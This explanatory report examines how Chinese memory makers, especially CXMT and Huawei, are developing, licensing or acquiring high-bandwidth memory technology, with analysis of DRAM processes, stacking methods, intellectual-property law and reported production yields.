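# How Chinese firms acquire advanced memory technology: independent development, licensing and know-how transfer

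## What does a firm need in order to make high-bandwidth memory?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips joined by vertical copper connections and placed right beside the processor that uses it. The processors that train and run large AI models depend on it. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. Export restrictions limit what Chinese buyers can get from these firms, and Chinese memory makers, above all ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), are trying to make their own.

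A firm in that position can develop the technology itself, buy or license the rights to it, or obtain know-how from firms that already have it, through people, suppliers and sometimes theft. How much each route can provide depends on what the product consists of and which parts of making it are difficult.

### Memory cells and the names of processes

DRAM, the working memory of computers, stores each bit in a cell, as charge in a tiny capacitor. A typical DRAM die, a single chip cut from a wafer, has about eight billion cells. Choe (2017), at the teardown firm TechInsights, measured Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM and found cells of 0.0026 square micrometres, each with a capacitance of 7.4 femtofarads. At around a volt, each capacitor holds a few tens of thousands of electrons. To reach that capacitance in such small cells, Samsung had to keep the capacitor's insulating layer uniform to within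 a few angstroms, or a few atoms.

Engineers usually describe how fine a DRAM process is by its half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeated lines on the chip. In Samsung's die, the strips of active silicon repeat every 36 nanometres, so the half-pitch is 18 nanometres. The other two sets of lines in the cell array repeat every 48 and 54 nanometres, so "18 nm" describes only the tightest pattern on the die.

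DRAM makers have since stopped giving the half-pitch in nanometres. The generation names they use instead show the order of one firm's processes but are a poor guide to anything else. Micron explains that the "10-nanometre class" covers half-pitches from 10 to 19 nanometres and includes generations called 1x, 1y, 1z and 1α. All About Circuits, an electronics trade site, gives nominal ranges of 19 to 17 nanometres for 1x, 16 to 14 for 1y and 13 to 11 for 1z. *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM*, a teardown in Semiconductor Engineering, put Micron's 1α at 14.4 nanometres, although those ranges would put it below 11.

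Printing such lines is the hard part, because the usual machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, roughly ten times the half-pitch, and cannot draw the pattern directly. Micron describes how chipmakers get around this. They print a line, coat its two sides with another material, and remove the original line, which leaves two finer lines. Repeating the process produces four. Samsung used this method, called quadruple patterning, for its 18-nanometre DRAM. EUV lithography, which Chinese firms cannot buy, uses 13.5-nanometre light and avoids much of this work. But Micron made its 1α DRAM without EUV, so the lack of it does not by itself prevent a firm from making 14-nanometre DRAM. The firm does need to carry out more than a thousand process and measurement steps, nearly all of them perfectly, because later layers bury any defect in an earlier one.

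### Why AI processors need the bandwidth

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for the limit this creates. A processor's attainable speed is the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*, where *P* is its peak rate of arithmetic, *B* is the memory bandwidth, and *I* is the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches. During generation *I* is low, because the processor uses each weight for only about one multiplication per fetch. *B* × *I* is then smaller than *P*, so extra arithmetic units sit idle.

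HBM raises *B* mainly by having many data lines. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, has 16 channels of 64 lines each, or 1,024 in all. At 9.6 gigabits a second per line, and eight bits to a byte, the stack delivers 1,228.8 gigabytes, or about 1.2 terabytes, a second. Rambus' *HBM3 Controller Product Brief* gives the same figure. An ordinary DDR5 memory module delivers about 51 gigabytes a second. The HBM3E stack is 24 times faster because it has sixteen times as many lines and each line is one and a half times as fast. Running that many lines is practical only over very short distances, so the stack has to sit next to the processor.

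If a model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, eight HBM3E stacks together could deliver them to the processor about 70 times a second. A single user could therefore receive at most about 70 tokens a second, however fast the processor calculates.

Successive generations have raised both numbers, as the list in Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, shows. (Their HBM3E row takes a top speed of 9.8 gigabits, slightly above the usual specification.)

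| Generation | Introduced | Data lines | Top speed per line (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most dies per stack | Nvidia processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | H100 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 16 | R100 |

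Peak bandwidth can overstate what a user gets. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements on four Nvidia processors running small models for one user at a time. The slowest, the L4, reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the H100 reached only 27%. This is a narrow case, and data centres usually serve many users at once. Still, the results suggest that a gap in HBM generations may not produce an equal gap in useful speed.

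### From wafer to finished stack

An HBM stack starts as DRAM wafers. The dies are larger than commodity DRAM dies, so the same output needs more factory capacity, but they do not require the newest lithography. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, the leading makers often used established processes for HBM2E and HBM3.

Making HBM first differs from making normal DRAM while the wafer is still in the fab. SK hynix etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper before it adds the metal wiring, as ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) will connect the layers vertically, and an HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 of them. Chen's *3D Integration* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, explains that only a chip fab can make vias partway through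 the chip process, while an outside packaging house can add them to a finished wafer but will struggle with deep and narrow holes. A DRAM maker that follows SK hynix's order therefore has to learn to make vias on its own production line, where stray copper can contaminate the wafers.

The firm must then thin the wafer. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021), an openly published paper, describes a process for making an HBM-like test stack in which the wafer is glued face down to a temporary carrier, thinned to 50 micrometres, and plated with copper pads on its newly exposed back. Commercial HBM needs even thinner layers. The whole HBM4 package can be at most 775 micrometres high, and a 16-die stack on its base has 17 layers, which leaves under 46 micrometres for each, including joints. Silicon that thin bends, and TrendForce,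 a market-research firm, says excessive grinding can also degrade a die's performance and make it easier to break.

A base die sits under the DRAM dies and carries signals between the stack and the processor. Manufacturers made it with a DRAM process up to and including HBM3E. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) notes that they have moved to a logic process, the kind used for processors, with HBM4. Memory firms now use logic foundries to make it. A newcomer can therefore make every die in an HBM3E stack on DRAM lines, but it also needs a logic manufacturer for HBM4.

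The established firms differ most in how they stack the dies. Samsung and Micron use thermal compression with a non-conductive film. Each die has solder bumps on its underside, covered by a sheet of film, and a machine heats the die and presses it down so that the solder joins and the film fills the gap. This is slow because the machine bonds the dies one at a time. SK hynix instead uses mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF), which melts all the solder joints in a single heating and then injects a liquid compound that hardens in the gaps. According to TrendForce, SK hynix claims that its method has roughly twice the thermal conductivity of the film, which matters a good deal in a stack of sixteen dies.

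The third method, hybrid bonding, uses no solder. The maker polishes two surfaces, presses them together so that the insulating material sticks, and heats them until the copper pads expand and touch. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) reports that the polished surface can vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, and that one particle smaller than a micrometre can hold many pads apart. Logic makers already use hybrid bonding in volume. Memory makers have put it off because JEDEC, the industry's standards body, raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, which left room for solder bumps in 16-high HBM4.

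Each added layer can ruin the dies already in the stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, about 89% of 12-die stacks will have no failed bonds; at 95% per bond, the share falls to 54%. Makers therefore test dies before stacking them, and SK hynix tests each finished stack again before sending it for assembly. The last step is to mount the stack and the processor side by side on a silicon interposer, which holds the fine wiring between them. A bad stack that gets this far can waste costly interposer space and possibly the processor.

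### Fine lithography and packaging skill

Of these steps, only making the DRAM cells and, from HBM4, the logic base die depends on fine lithography. The bumps in the published test stack are 40 micrometres apart, more than a thousand times the spacing of the finest lines in Samsung's 18 nm die. *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages* (Do, Wee and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanical and thermal failures that occur in a stack. Copper expands more than the silicon around it and pushes up out of the surface, dies warp as the compound cures, and underfill leaves voids between the bumps. The voids trap heat, which widens the cracks.

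Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware has written that assembling an HBM-like stack is less challenging than making a 10-nanometre-class DRAM device. He also writes, in *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, that HBM is substantially harder to make than ordinary DRAM. HBM is harder overall because it requires both making the die and assembling the stack. On this view, a firm that already makes good DRAM has done the harder half but must still learn stack assembly, which is a quite different trade.

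SK hynix, which invented HBM, took a long time to learn to make it well. It began research on TSVs in the early 2000s and made the first HBM in 2013, but says it did not lead the market until HBM2E in 2019. In between, it developed a packaging method that seemed better than the old one but had unexpected reliability problems, so it switched to another method, MR-MUF. Four years later, 12-layer HBM3 required dies 40% thinner with gaps 13% narrower. The original MR-MUF process could not easily control the bending of these dies, and the engineers had to rework it.

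### What anyone can read

JEDEC publishes the interface standards for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and anyone can download them from its website. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory DRAM (HBM3)* (2023) runs to 270 pages and covers the channels, the width of the data bus and how the memory communicates with the processor. The HBM4 standard followed in April 2025. A Chinese maker can learn from these standards what its stack must do to work with a processor designed for HBM. The standards don't specify how to build the stack, so two stacks with different solder, underfill and bonding methods can both comply.

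Patents and research papers give more detail about manufacturing. For example, SK hynix presented its hybrid-bonding work at a 2023 packaging conference, and a competitor could learn from the summary in Chip Scale Review (2024) that the method makes the package 15% thinner and that plasma treatment is a key process. Teardowns also show the dimensions and materials of finished products.

A competitor cannot look up how to make high-bandwidth memory repeatedly at a profit. SK hynix says that its improved MR-MUF relies on "new protective materials" but does not name them. Choosing such materials is difficult because, as Do and colleagues explain, more filler helps the compound carry heat away but also makes it thicker, so it may fail to flow between the bumps. The right mixture depends on the gap, the die and the temperature. When SK hynix announced better results on a 12-die hybrid-bonded stack,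 it withheld the yield, according to Zafar in *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack*. CXMT does not publish its HBM yields either. The most valuable unpublished information is probably the record of what failed, including which settings cracked the dies, which cleaning step left residue, and what the engineers changed afterwards.

The specialised companies that sell machines to memory makers hold some of this knowledge, because they develop processes along with the hardware. Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* describes a polishing tool that monitors the wafer and corrects itself as it works. A firm that buys this tool also gets a little of the toolmaker's experience.

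### Patents, trade secrets and skill

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, generally for twenty years from filing, in return for publishing a description of it. A patent licence is essentially a promise not to sue, so it permits the licensee to use something it could already read about. The description must be good enough for a skilled engineer to carry out the invention, but it need not include the settings at which a particular factory gets nine good stacks out of ten, and firms often file before they have run into their production problems. A licence alone therefore transfers comparatively little know-how. Some contracts transfer more by adding documents, training or visiting engineers.

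A firm can also have the skill to use a technology but lack the patent holder's permission. AMD has sold processors with hybrid-bonded memory in volume for years. In 2025 Adeia, which owns many bonding patents, sued AMD for allegedly infringing ten of them, Tom's Hardware reports. If Adeia is right, AMD and its manufacturer were able to use hybrid bonding but did not have the permission they needed.

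Unlike a patent owner, the owner of a trade secret does not publish the information. The law protects the secret against improper taking for as long as it stays confidential, but not against a rival who works out the same recipe by experiment or by buying the product and taking it apart. A patent owner can sue such a rival, since independent invention is generally no defence to patent infringement. A firm may therefore need a licence even for technology it developed honestly, and may still have years of development to do after getting one.

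Tacit skill is harder to regulate by law. An engineer who has spent ten years on underfill may be able to tell from an X-ray of a bad joint which setting to change, without ever having written the rule down. The engineer may generally use that ability at a new employer, but generally may not take the old employer's files or pass on its confidential settings from memory. General skill can be very hard to distinguish from a specific secret.

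### Three routes, and how they mix

*Independent development* here means a firm works out the process with its own engineers and experiments. It may use the public standard, papers, teardowns and purchased machines, as every memory maker does. *Licensing or purchase* means it acquires rights, usually patents, from their owner. *Know-how transfer* means it acquires another organisation's working knowledge of how to run a process, whether on paper or in people's heads.

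The third route can be lawful. SK hynix used it in 2018 when it hired Kangwook Lee, who had earned his doctorate and worked as a professor at Tohoku University in Japan. The company credits him with applying MR-MUF to HBM2E. Support from a toolmaker's engineers is also lawful unless export rules forbid it. The route becomes unlawful when someone takes or uses confidential information without permission, which can break trade-secret law, rules on sensitive national technology, or both.

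A firm can acquire different parts of a product by different routes. Even Samsung's 18 nm DRAM contained a type of one-time-programmable cell from an outside company, Kilopass, according to Choe. HBM suits this approach because making the dies and stacking them require very different skills. The Samsung recipe at issue in South Korea's cases over CXMT covers how to make 18 nm DRAM. A firm that had it would still have to learn how to grind a wafer to a few tens of micrometres and bond twelve of its dies without cracking them, perhaps by trial and error or by hiring people who have done it before. A firm could also develop its DRAM legitimately and steal a competitor's stacking method. Evidence about how a Chinese maker acquired one of these technologies is therefore little help in determining how it acquired the other.

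## How far have Chinese firms got?

By early December 2026 CXMT was, according to press reports, making small amounts of HBM3E and discarding or reworking most of it. Huawei was selling AI processors with memory of its own design, without saying who made it. No other Chinese firm had a confirmed HBM product. CXMT has not confirmed the reports about its HBM3E, and most of what is known comes from anonymous sources. Many of the articles repeat one another, so a dozen of them may be based on the same two or three conversations.

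### CXMT's record since 2024

The first claim dates from August 2024, when Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT had begun mass production of HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016. The report relied on one article in a Taiwanese trade paper and gave no yield figure. The timing also casts doubt on it, because CXMT had started buying tools for HBM only earlier that year, and a firm typically needs at least one year, more likely two, to go from buying tools to mass production with decent yields. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) states that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. If that is right, what was reported as mass production in 2024 was at most a small run.

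In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that, according to unnamed sources, CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3, made on its 16 nm process, to Huawei and its partners. CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and to finish developing HBM3E in 2027. The article put CXMT's yield below that of the top makers but added that some reports had it only narrowly behind Samsung's. *長鑫高頻寬記憶體 2026年量產*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, traced much the same story to a Chinese semiconductor outlet and repeated the Samsung comparison, which no later report has supported.

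The HBM3 plan then slipped. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba, 2026) relayed a ZDNet Korea report that CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not ordered materials for mass production and had only enough for a sample run. An unnamed person in the semiconductor industry thought mass production was unlikely that year. The report about orders is somewhat better evidence than a rumoured yield, because a supplier knows first-hand whether a customer has ordered materials.

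At about the end of August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, which was earlier than planned. Tom's Hardware described this as risk production, an early run made before the process is fully qualified, and said that two firms were testing the memory with their processors: Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon. They could use it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests go well. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*, which relays a Korea Herald article about the same story, noted that none of the three companies had confirmed it and quoted Neil Shah of the market-research firm Counterpoint, who called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale". In September, the Chinese trade outlet 虎嗅网's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026), an analysis of CXMT's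 newest DRAM process, also treated HBM as the firm's weak spot and HBM3E as a trial product without official confirmation.

The most detailed account is a Reuters report of 28 October 2026, carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Two people familiar with the matter said that about 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specification, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. One expected limited production to begin within two months, and one said that in testing the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard design and an updated one meant to raise the yield. CXMT did not respond to Reuters, and SK hynix did not immediately comment on the estimate of its yield.

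The remark about performance comes from one person, who gave no figure. If it refers to bandwidth, a product nearer to HBM3 than to HBM3E would deliver less than about 1,024 gigabytes a second per stack, the midpoint between the two. The data lines in CXMT's product would then run at less than 8 gigabits a second each, compared with up to 9.6 in the usual HBM3E specification.

This may help to explain why HBM3 came late and HBM3E early. CXMT could have improved its delayed HBM3 and called it HBM3E. But no source says it did, and the people who spoke to Reuters said CXMT had begun developing HBM3E internally as early as 2024, which suggests a separate project.

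凤凰网's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), posted on the Chinese news portal on 5 December, gives a later and more favourable figure. It relays a research note in which Morgan Stanley reportedly said that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM3E in November with a 40% yield, which would reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. The date fits the Reuters account, in which limited production was due by late December, and "mass production" may be a larger term for the same event. A rise from 20–30% to 40% is possible, since the updated design was meant to raise the yield, but the two figures may measure different things. The post is a second-hand account on a platform where users upload their own material, so 40% deserves less weight than the Reuters range for now.

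凤凰网 adds that Samsung and SK hynix reportedly had yields of only 10% to 20% when they started mass production in 2024. If so, CXMT's start is not bad, and it is fairer to compare how quickly it improves with how quickly the Korean firms did.

Estimates of how far CXMT lags behind range from about two years to five, in large part because they compare different things. CXMT's first small run came two years after SK hynix and Samsung began commercial production of HBM3E in 2024. If CXMT's memory actually performs like HBM3, which appeared in 2022, the lag is closer to four years. Meanwhile, Samsung was already expanding sales of HBM4 in July 2026 and sending customers samples of HBM4's successor, according to Reuters.

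### What a yield of 25% means

A stack works only if every layer does, so the success rate for each layer is much higher than the yield for the whole stack. If a stack has eight DRAM layers that are equally likely to fail, and failures are independent, the success rate per layer is the eighth root of the stack yield. For CXMT, a stack yield of 25%, the middle of the Reuters range, corresponds to about 84% per layer. SK hynix's 70% corresponds to about 96%.

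The table shows the same calculation for the other reported yields. It also gives the number of DRAM dies used per good stack, assuming the maker scraps failed stacks whole, and the yield the maker would get with twelve layers at the same success rate.

| Yield of 8-layer stacks | Success per layer | DRAM dies used per good stack | Yield with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 40 | 9% |
| 25% | 84% | 32 | 13% |
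| 30% | 86% | 27 | 16% |
| 40% | 89% | 20 | 25% |
| 70% | 96% | 11 | 59% |

At a 25% yield, CXMT uses 32 dies to get one good stack of eight, while SK hynix uses between 11 and 12. Besides the wasted silicon, CXMT loses the profit it could have made by using the same factory capacity for ordinary DRAM. Tom's Hardware puts the gross margin on CXMT's main business at nearly 85% in the first half of 2026. The waste would be much greater with taller stacks. Even the leaders have trouble at twelve layers, and SK hynix said on its third-quarter earnings call that reducing stack height is a way to get more stacks from the same capacity.

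The calculation attributes all the losses to stacking, but some dies fail on the wafer, some base dies fail, and some finished stacks work but run too slowly. Reuters defines yield as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specification, but doesn't say how many layers CXMT's stacks have or at which step it counts the failures. The same details are missing for the SK hynix figure. If it refers to twelve-layer stacks, the calculation gives SK hynix a success rate of about 97% per layer.

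*2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short item on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, divides the losses quite differently. It gives CXMT's eight-layer stack an overall yield of 20%, with 30% in the front end, where CXMT makes the wafers, and 70% in the back end, where it stacks and packages the dies. The wording is garbled and the site gives no clear source for the split, but the two figures multiply to 21%, close to the stated total. If the split is right, CXMT would stack dies about as well as SK hynix does in the table, and its main problem would be making the dies.

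That source is too weak to rely on. It does show that problems in either making the dies or stacking them could produce a 20% yield, so an outsider cannot tell from the overall figure which skill CXMT still lacks.

A firm would not normally start selling a product with a yield this low, but CXMT's customers have few alternatives. The United States placed advanced HBM under export controls in December 2024, and Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers had turned to unofficial channels, where the memory can cost several times more. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. One of Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory, but buyers who cannot legally get the foreign product may well pay the higher price.

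### The Shanghai plant and the prospectus

CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that the plant will cost at least ¥17.1 billion ($2.5 billion) and have a capacity of about 30,000 units a month, but doesn't specify whether a unit is a wafer or a finished stack. Wafers seem far more likely, because if the units were stacks, CXMT would be spending nearly $7,000 for each stack of yearly capacity. A wafer carries hundreds of dies, so a plant that handles 30,000 wafers a month would be large.

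Sources disagree on when the plant was due to open. In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that it would start up by the end of 2025, while 聯合新聞網, in a similar report, gave the end of 2026. The plant was still under construction in late November 2026, with completion due by the end of the year, so either the project slipped by a year or DIGITIMES had the wrong date. CXMT is also building a large DRAM factory in Shanghai that is to include HBM lines, with volume production in 2027. Completion of the first plant in late 2026 and volume production in Shanghai in 2027 both fit reports that CXMT will expand its HBM output in 2027. Until then, it has little capacity to do so.

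CXMT's own documents contain much less about HBM. The company raised ¥57.9 billion when it listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026, but its prospectus lists no HBM project, according to Tom's Hardware. IT之家's *长鑫科技：2026 年 LPDDR 系列产品实现 781.91 亿元收入，占营业收入比例 52.02%* (2026) summarises the company's record of a meeting with investors, which divides its products into two main families, DDR for computers and servers and LPDDR for phones. In the first half of 2026, DDR brought in 46.22% of revenue and LPDDR 52.02%, leaving 1.76%, or about ¥2.6 billion ($390 million), for everything else. Unless CXMT counts HBM as a kind of DDR, its HBM sales in those six months were at most that sum, and probably far less.

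These figures stop before the HBM3E run began, so they do not contradict the reports about it. They are evidence against the older claim that the firm had been mass-producing HBM2 since August 2024, because that production would have appeared in the figures by mid-2026.

The omission of HBM from CXMT's prospectus is weak evidence that its HBM project is small, and no evidence that the project does not exist. A prospectus lists the projects a company plans to fund with the money it raises, and CXMT can pay for HBM without that money. Its profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone was ¥54.4 billion, about three times the reported cost of the packaging plant. CXMT also has a reason to keep quiet, since US export controls aim to stop it from making HBM. Because the prospectus omits the project, public information about it depends on unnamed sources.

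Some in South Korea suspect Chinese firms of exaggerating. An unnamed industry figure quoted in 조's article for the Korean news agency Newspim, *중 CXMT "선수금 16배 늘었다"…삼성·SK 추격할 양산 경쟁력은 미지수*, said that Chinese firms often announce technical achievements beyond what they can mass-produce. The warning may be fair in general, although it comes from CXMT's competitors. It fits HBM3E poorly, because CXMT has announced nothing about it and the most detailed leak was unflattering. Another industry figure in the article made the more useful point that even Korean firms do not clearly know how much Chinese makers produce.

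### Huawei's own memory

Huawei has disclosed far more about its HBM than CXMT has, though not everything. In *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, an article in a Chinese business daily, 王 (2026) reports that Xu Zhijun, then Huawei's rotating chairman, announced two self-designed types at the company's conference in September 2025. HiBL 1.0, the cheaper type, is intended for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage at which a language model processes the user's prompt. HiZQ 2.0, the faster type, is intended for training models and generating their answers.

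The division makes technical sense because, during prefill, the processor handles many tokens together and uses each weight it fetches many times. It therefore needs less memory bandwidth than during generation for the same amount of arithmetic.

unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026), from a Hong Kong technology site, matches each type to a processor in Huawei's Ascend series. 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) gives the capacities:

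| Memory | Processor | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBL 1.0 | Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| HiZQ 2.0 | Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM3E with 8 TB/s of bandwidth, both twice the 950DT's figures. These totals are for a whole processor, so identifying the generation of Huawei's memory also requires the number of stacks. If the 950DT carries four stacks, each holds 36 GB and delivers 1 TB/s, which would place the memory between HBM3 and HBM3E. With eight stacks, each would deliver 0.5 TB/s, only a little faster than HBM2E.

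The HiBL memory has reached the market, at least in name. In March 2026 Huawei launched the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR that has 112 GB of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware. That is seven-eighths of the 128 GB announced for the processor. Makers sometimes disable part of a chip or memory so that they can sell units with defects, which could explain the fraction, but this is a guess.

The memory's maker is unknown. Huawei has no memory factory, so "self-designed" can refer only to the design. CXMT is the obvious candidate because it had reportedly sent Huawei HBM3 samples by October 2025. But if ZDNet Korea was right that CXMT still had supplies only for a sample run of HBM3 in 2026, it could hardly have been mass-producing that memory for a card launched in March. The dies might instead come from an older CXMT product, another Chinese firm, or a stock of foreign dies. Huawei may also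 have shipped very few cards. A teardown could probably show who made the dies, because a die's layout and dimensions usually identify its maker.

Huawei's next step is more ambitious, but so far it is only on paper. The draft programme of ISSCC, a leading chip conference, lists a Huawei paper for February 2027 on a custom HBM with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4. The design joins five layers by hybrid bonding, one whole wafer to another, and builds the memory controller into the stack. It would suit a firm with slower DRAM, because each line needs to carry only 4 gigabits a second to match an HBM4 stack's bandwidth, half the speed HBM4 needs.

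Bonding whole wafers also means that the maker cannot leave out dies that failed their tests, so bad dies end up in stacks with good ones. If 90% of the dies on each of five wafers work and the defects fall at random, only 59% of the stacks will have five good layers, even with perfect bonding. unwire.hk notes that the manufacturer, yield and prospects for mass production are undisclosed. 王 adds that it is unclear whether the design is connected with the memory planned for the Ascend series. CXMT is working on the same bonding method and, according to unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026), will present an ordinary DDR5 memory chip made with hybrid bonding at the conference.

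Huawei does not seem to expect its own supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to be sufficient soon. A substantial share of the HBM in its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will reportedly still come from Samsung and SK hynix.

### Tongfu, XMC, SwaySure and YMTC

Reports about Chinese HBM regularly mention four other firms, all of which Tom's Hardware surveyed in November 2026. None has confirmed that it produces HBM.

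Tongfu packages chips for other companies. It has reportedly sampled HBM2 and worked on HBM samples with CXMT, but its own filings mention only DRAM and flash memory packaging. Mujtaba reports that JCET, another Chinese packaging firm, showed an HBM3E packaging design at the Semicon China 2026 trade fair, with a target of 960 gigabytes a second per stack. That is about three-quarters of what HBM3E can deliver. JCET cannot manufacture the product itself and would need a partner.

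XMC, a chip foundry in Wuhan with experience in stacking and joining chips, has been building an HBM line since February 2024. The line's planned capacity is 3,000 wafers a month. That is a tenth of the figure for CXMT's Shanghai plant, if that figure also counts wafers. No production has been confirmed. YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, controlled XMC until July 2026.

SwaySure, founded in Shenzhen in 2022 with state money, reportedly has Huawei's backing, which makes it an obvious candidate to supply Huawei. But its factory is unfinished, and Jim Handy, an analyst at Objective Analysis, doubts that the planned 28 nm production line could make HBM. Fujian Jinhua, which sells most of its output to Huawei, makes older DDR4 memory on a 25 nm process and has not shown that it can make HBM either.

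YMTC has the most to build on as it tries to enter DRAM, because it already runs two large flash factories. One of those factories processes about 5,000 wafers a month of phone memory for research and testing, but YMTC does not plan to mass-produce that product. It plans to make a more advanced DRAM with a new type of cell at its third factory if the DRAM passes qualification. The third factory should start in late 2026 or 2027 and reach about 50,000 wafers a month during 2027. YMTC has earmarked roughly half of that factory's output for DRAM, or about 25,000 wafers a month, compared with about 300,000 at CXMT's existing plants. YMTC does not appear to make HBM yet, and it would first have to prove that it can make the DRAM dies.

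## What did they develop themselves?

CXMT has made very little HBM, so its ordinary DRAM is the best evidence of what it can develop itself. It has put four DRAM processes into mass production since 2019, all without EUV lithography, and TechInsights has taken apart and measured products from the first three. YMTC's flash memory is a different kind of evidence, because foreign firms have followed a Chinese design in flash.

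### From DDR4 to LPDDR6

CXMT's first product, in 2019, was DDR4, then the usual memory for PCs and servers. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm (22 nm) 8 Gb DDR4 Process Flow Full* describes the chip as the first 8-gigabit DRAM die from China. Choe (2025), in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, gives TechInsights' measurements of the process used to make it, G1, and of two later processes. There seems to have been no G2, since CXMT's draft prospectus for its share sale, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), skips from the first generation to the third.

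| Process | Product | Active half-pitch | Feature size | Cell area (µm²) | Nearest foreign generation | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | DDR4 | 22.5 nm | 23.8 nm | 0.0044 | Second of the 20 nm class | TechInsights |
| G3 | LPDDR4X | 17.0 nm | 18.0 nm | 0.0025 | 1x | TechInsights |
| G4 | DDR5 | 14.9 nm | 16.0 nm | 0.0020 | 1z | TechInsights |
| G5 | LPDDR5X | 11.95 nm | Not published | Not published | 1a to 1c, depending on the source | CXMT only |

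Press reports call G4 both a 16 nm and a 15 nm process, and both are right. The 15 nm figure is the active half-pitch, which describes only the tightest lines on the die. The 16 nm figure is the feature size, which describes the whole cell. In Choe's table, the cell area is always about 7.8 times the square of the feature size. The other two sets of lines on G4 repeat every 41.7 and 47.9 nm, which gives a cell area of 1,997 square nanometres and therefore a feature size of 16 nm. Choe later told Tom's Hardware that the smallest active half-pitch on G4 was 14.8 nm, slightly below the figure in his table.

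A TechInsights summary reposted by SemiWiki put CXMT three years behind with G4, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had begun mass-producing 16-gigabit DDR5 chips in 2021. CXMT had caught up a little by skipping the 17 nm generation that the others used. Its DDR5 die measures 67 square millimetres, about the same as the leaders' dies in 2021. By the time CXMT's die appeared, Samsung had shrunk its own to 48.9 square millimetres, according to an unofficial teardown in Tom's Hardware's *China-made DDR5 memory chips use less advanced chipmaking technology*. CXMT therefore gets roughly a quarter fewer DDR5 dies from each wafer. This fits the estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) that each bit of DDR5 costs CXMT over 30% more to make than it costs the leaders.

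CXMT announced G5 on 20 September 2026. The company says G5's half-pitch is 11.95 nanometres, according to *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. TechInsights had not analysed G5 by November, and opinions of how advanced it is vary widely. CXMT vice-president Luo Xiaodong said the company's manufacturing was on par with the most advanced processes in mass production, according to The Insider's *Китай приблизился к Samsung, SK Hynix и Micron в производстве DRAM*, a Russian article relaying Reuters. A headline in the Chinese trade outlet 虎嗅网 put G5 at 1c, the leaders' newest generation, while Morningstar's *An analysis of CXMT’s prospects ahead of its IPO* rates it equal to 1a, two generations older.

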